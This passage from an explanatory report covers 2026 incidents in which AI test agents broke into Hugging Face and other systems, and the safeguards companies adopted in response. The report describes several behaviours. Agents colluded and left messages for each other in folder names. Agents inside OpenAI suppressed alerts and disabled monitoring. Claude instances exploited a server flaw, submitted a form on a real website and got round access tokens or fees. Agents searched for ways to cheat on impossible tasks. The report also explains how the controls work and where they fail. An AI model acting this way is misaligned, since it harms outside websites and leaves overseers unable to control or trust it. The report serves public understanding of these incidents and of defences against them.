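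OpenAI separated the agents' credentials on 5 and 6 July, before the break-in, by no longer giving new test runs the credential that many runs had shared. Separate credentials make it easier to see which agent did what, but they did not stop the agents from cooperating. Two days later, the agents were leaving messages in folder names on the package server.

The company also expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write while they work. OpenAI claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI therefore plans to escalate alerts when agents coordinate without authorisation. In August, it was still building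 tools to stop all tests of a given type at once and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Agents can also interfere with monitoring. California's attorney general says that in early October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Limits on a network gateway that the agents can't change apply regardless of how the agents explain themselves.

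Instructions and automatic review may help as well. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses for Codex reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each July run OpenAI tested. These protections existed in July, but the test agents ran without them.

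Developers could also let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit for stopping. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. With the option to stop, such agents would have less reason to search the internet or ask other agents for help. OpenAI suspects that training its models to work in teams taught them to cooperate where they shouldn't, and it plans more training on when to distrust messages from other agents.

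Anthropic's changes followed cybersecurity incidents that it had disclosed by September. In those incidents, according to the company, a single instance of Claude acted without trying to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

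Anthropic then searched its records for less serious cases. It found that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around an access token or a fee to reach data. On 9 October, the company announced it had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case Anthropic described, but developers can more easily catch cases they already know about. Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found or how many records it searched.

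Turning off internet access reliably protects other people's websites, but it rules out tests that need the live web. It also applies only to Anthropic's own evaluations, and customers' agents still use the web. Limits on each task and site would therefore have to cover most of the traffic that websites receive.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

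The suit relies on two state laws. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. The other covers public nuisances, which interfere with the rights of a whole community. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation of the business-practices law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misled customer could produce a far larger sum, but the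 court-ordered changes may matter more in either case.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards since July. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The case could help settle whether a developer is liable when its own agents harm outsiders without anyone ordering them to. It will probably be less relevant to cases where a customer sends 1,000 agents to an online shop, or a volunteer publishes a framework without a rate limit.

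Liability could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents. A company that expects its disclosures to appear in a lawsuit may publish even less, unless the law requires it to report.

### Models and software without these limits

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and write software that ignores every limit in this section. No provider can then compare accounts, and only the operator can switch the agents off. An operator who uses a hosted model can also write their own software to avoid per-site limits, but the provider can still see the prompts. Removing a limit from an open-source framework may take a few minutes.

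The controls therefore depend mostly on who runs the agents and whether that person wants to avoid them.

| Campaign | Would limits in the agent software work? | Could a model provider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, in a hosted agent product | Yes, if the agents can't bypass them | Yes |
| Accidental, with an open-weight model and a common framework | Often, because most users keep the defaults | No |
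| Heavy but honest use, with the customer's own software and a hosted model | Only if the customer adds them | Partly |
| Hostile, with a hosted model | No, if the operator writes the software | Partly, until the operator moves elsewhere |
| Hostile, with an open-weight model | No | No |

Accidental campaigns are the easiest to prevent with a default limit on how many agents a framework can start. A student who asks an agent to collect prices, without realising that it could start 1,000 others, has no reason to remove the limit. The limit would protect websites whether the student used a hosted model or a downloaded one, so frameworks can prevent some campaigns that no model provider can see.

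In the two largest campaigns of 2026, OpenAI ran both the models and the software around them, so it could have applied every control discussed here. The human spies behind the 2025 campaign used Claude, and Anthropic was able to ban their accounts. But these cases may overstate how much AI companies can do, because such companies helped to uncover or explain all three. A campaign that ran on downloaded models would leave evidence mainly with its victims, who might never learn that AI agents were involved.
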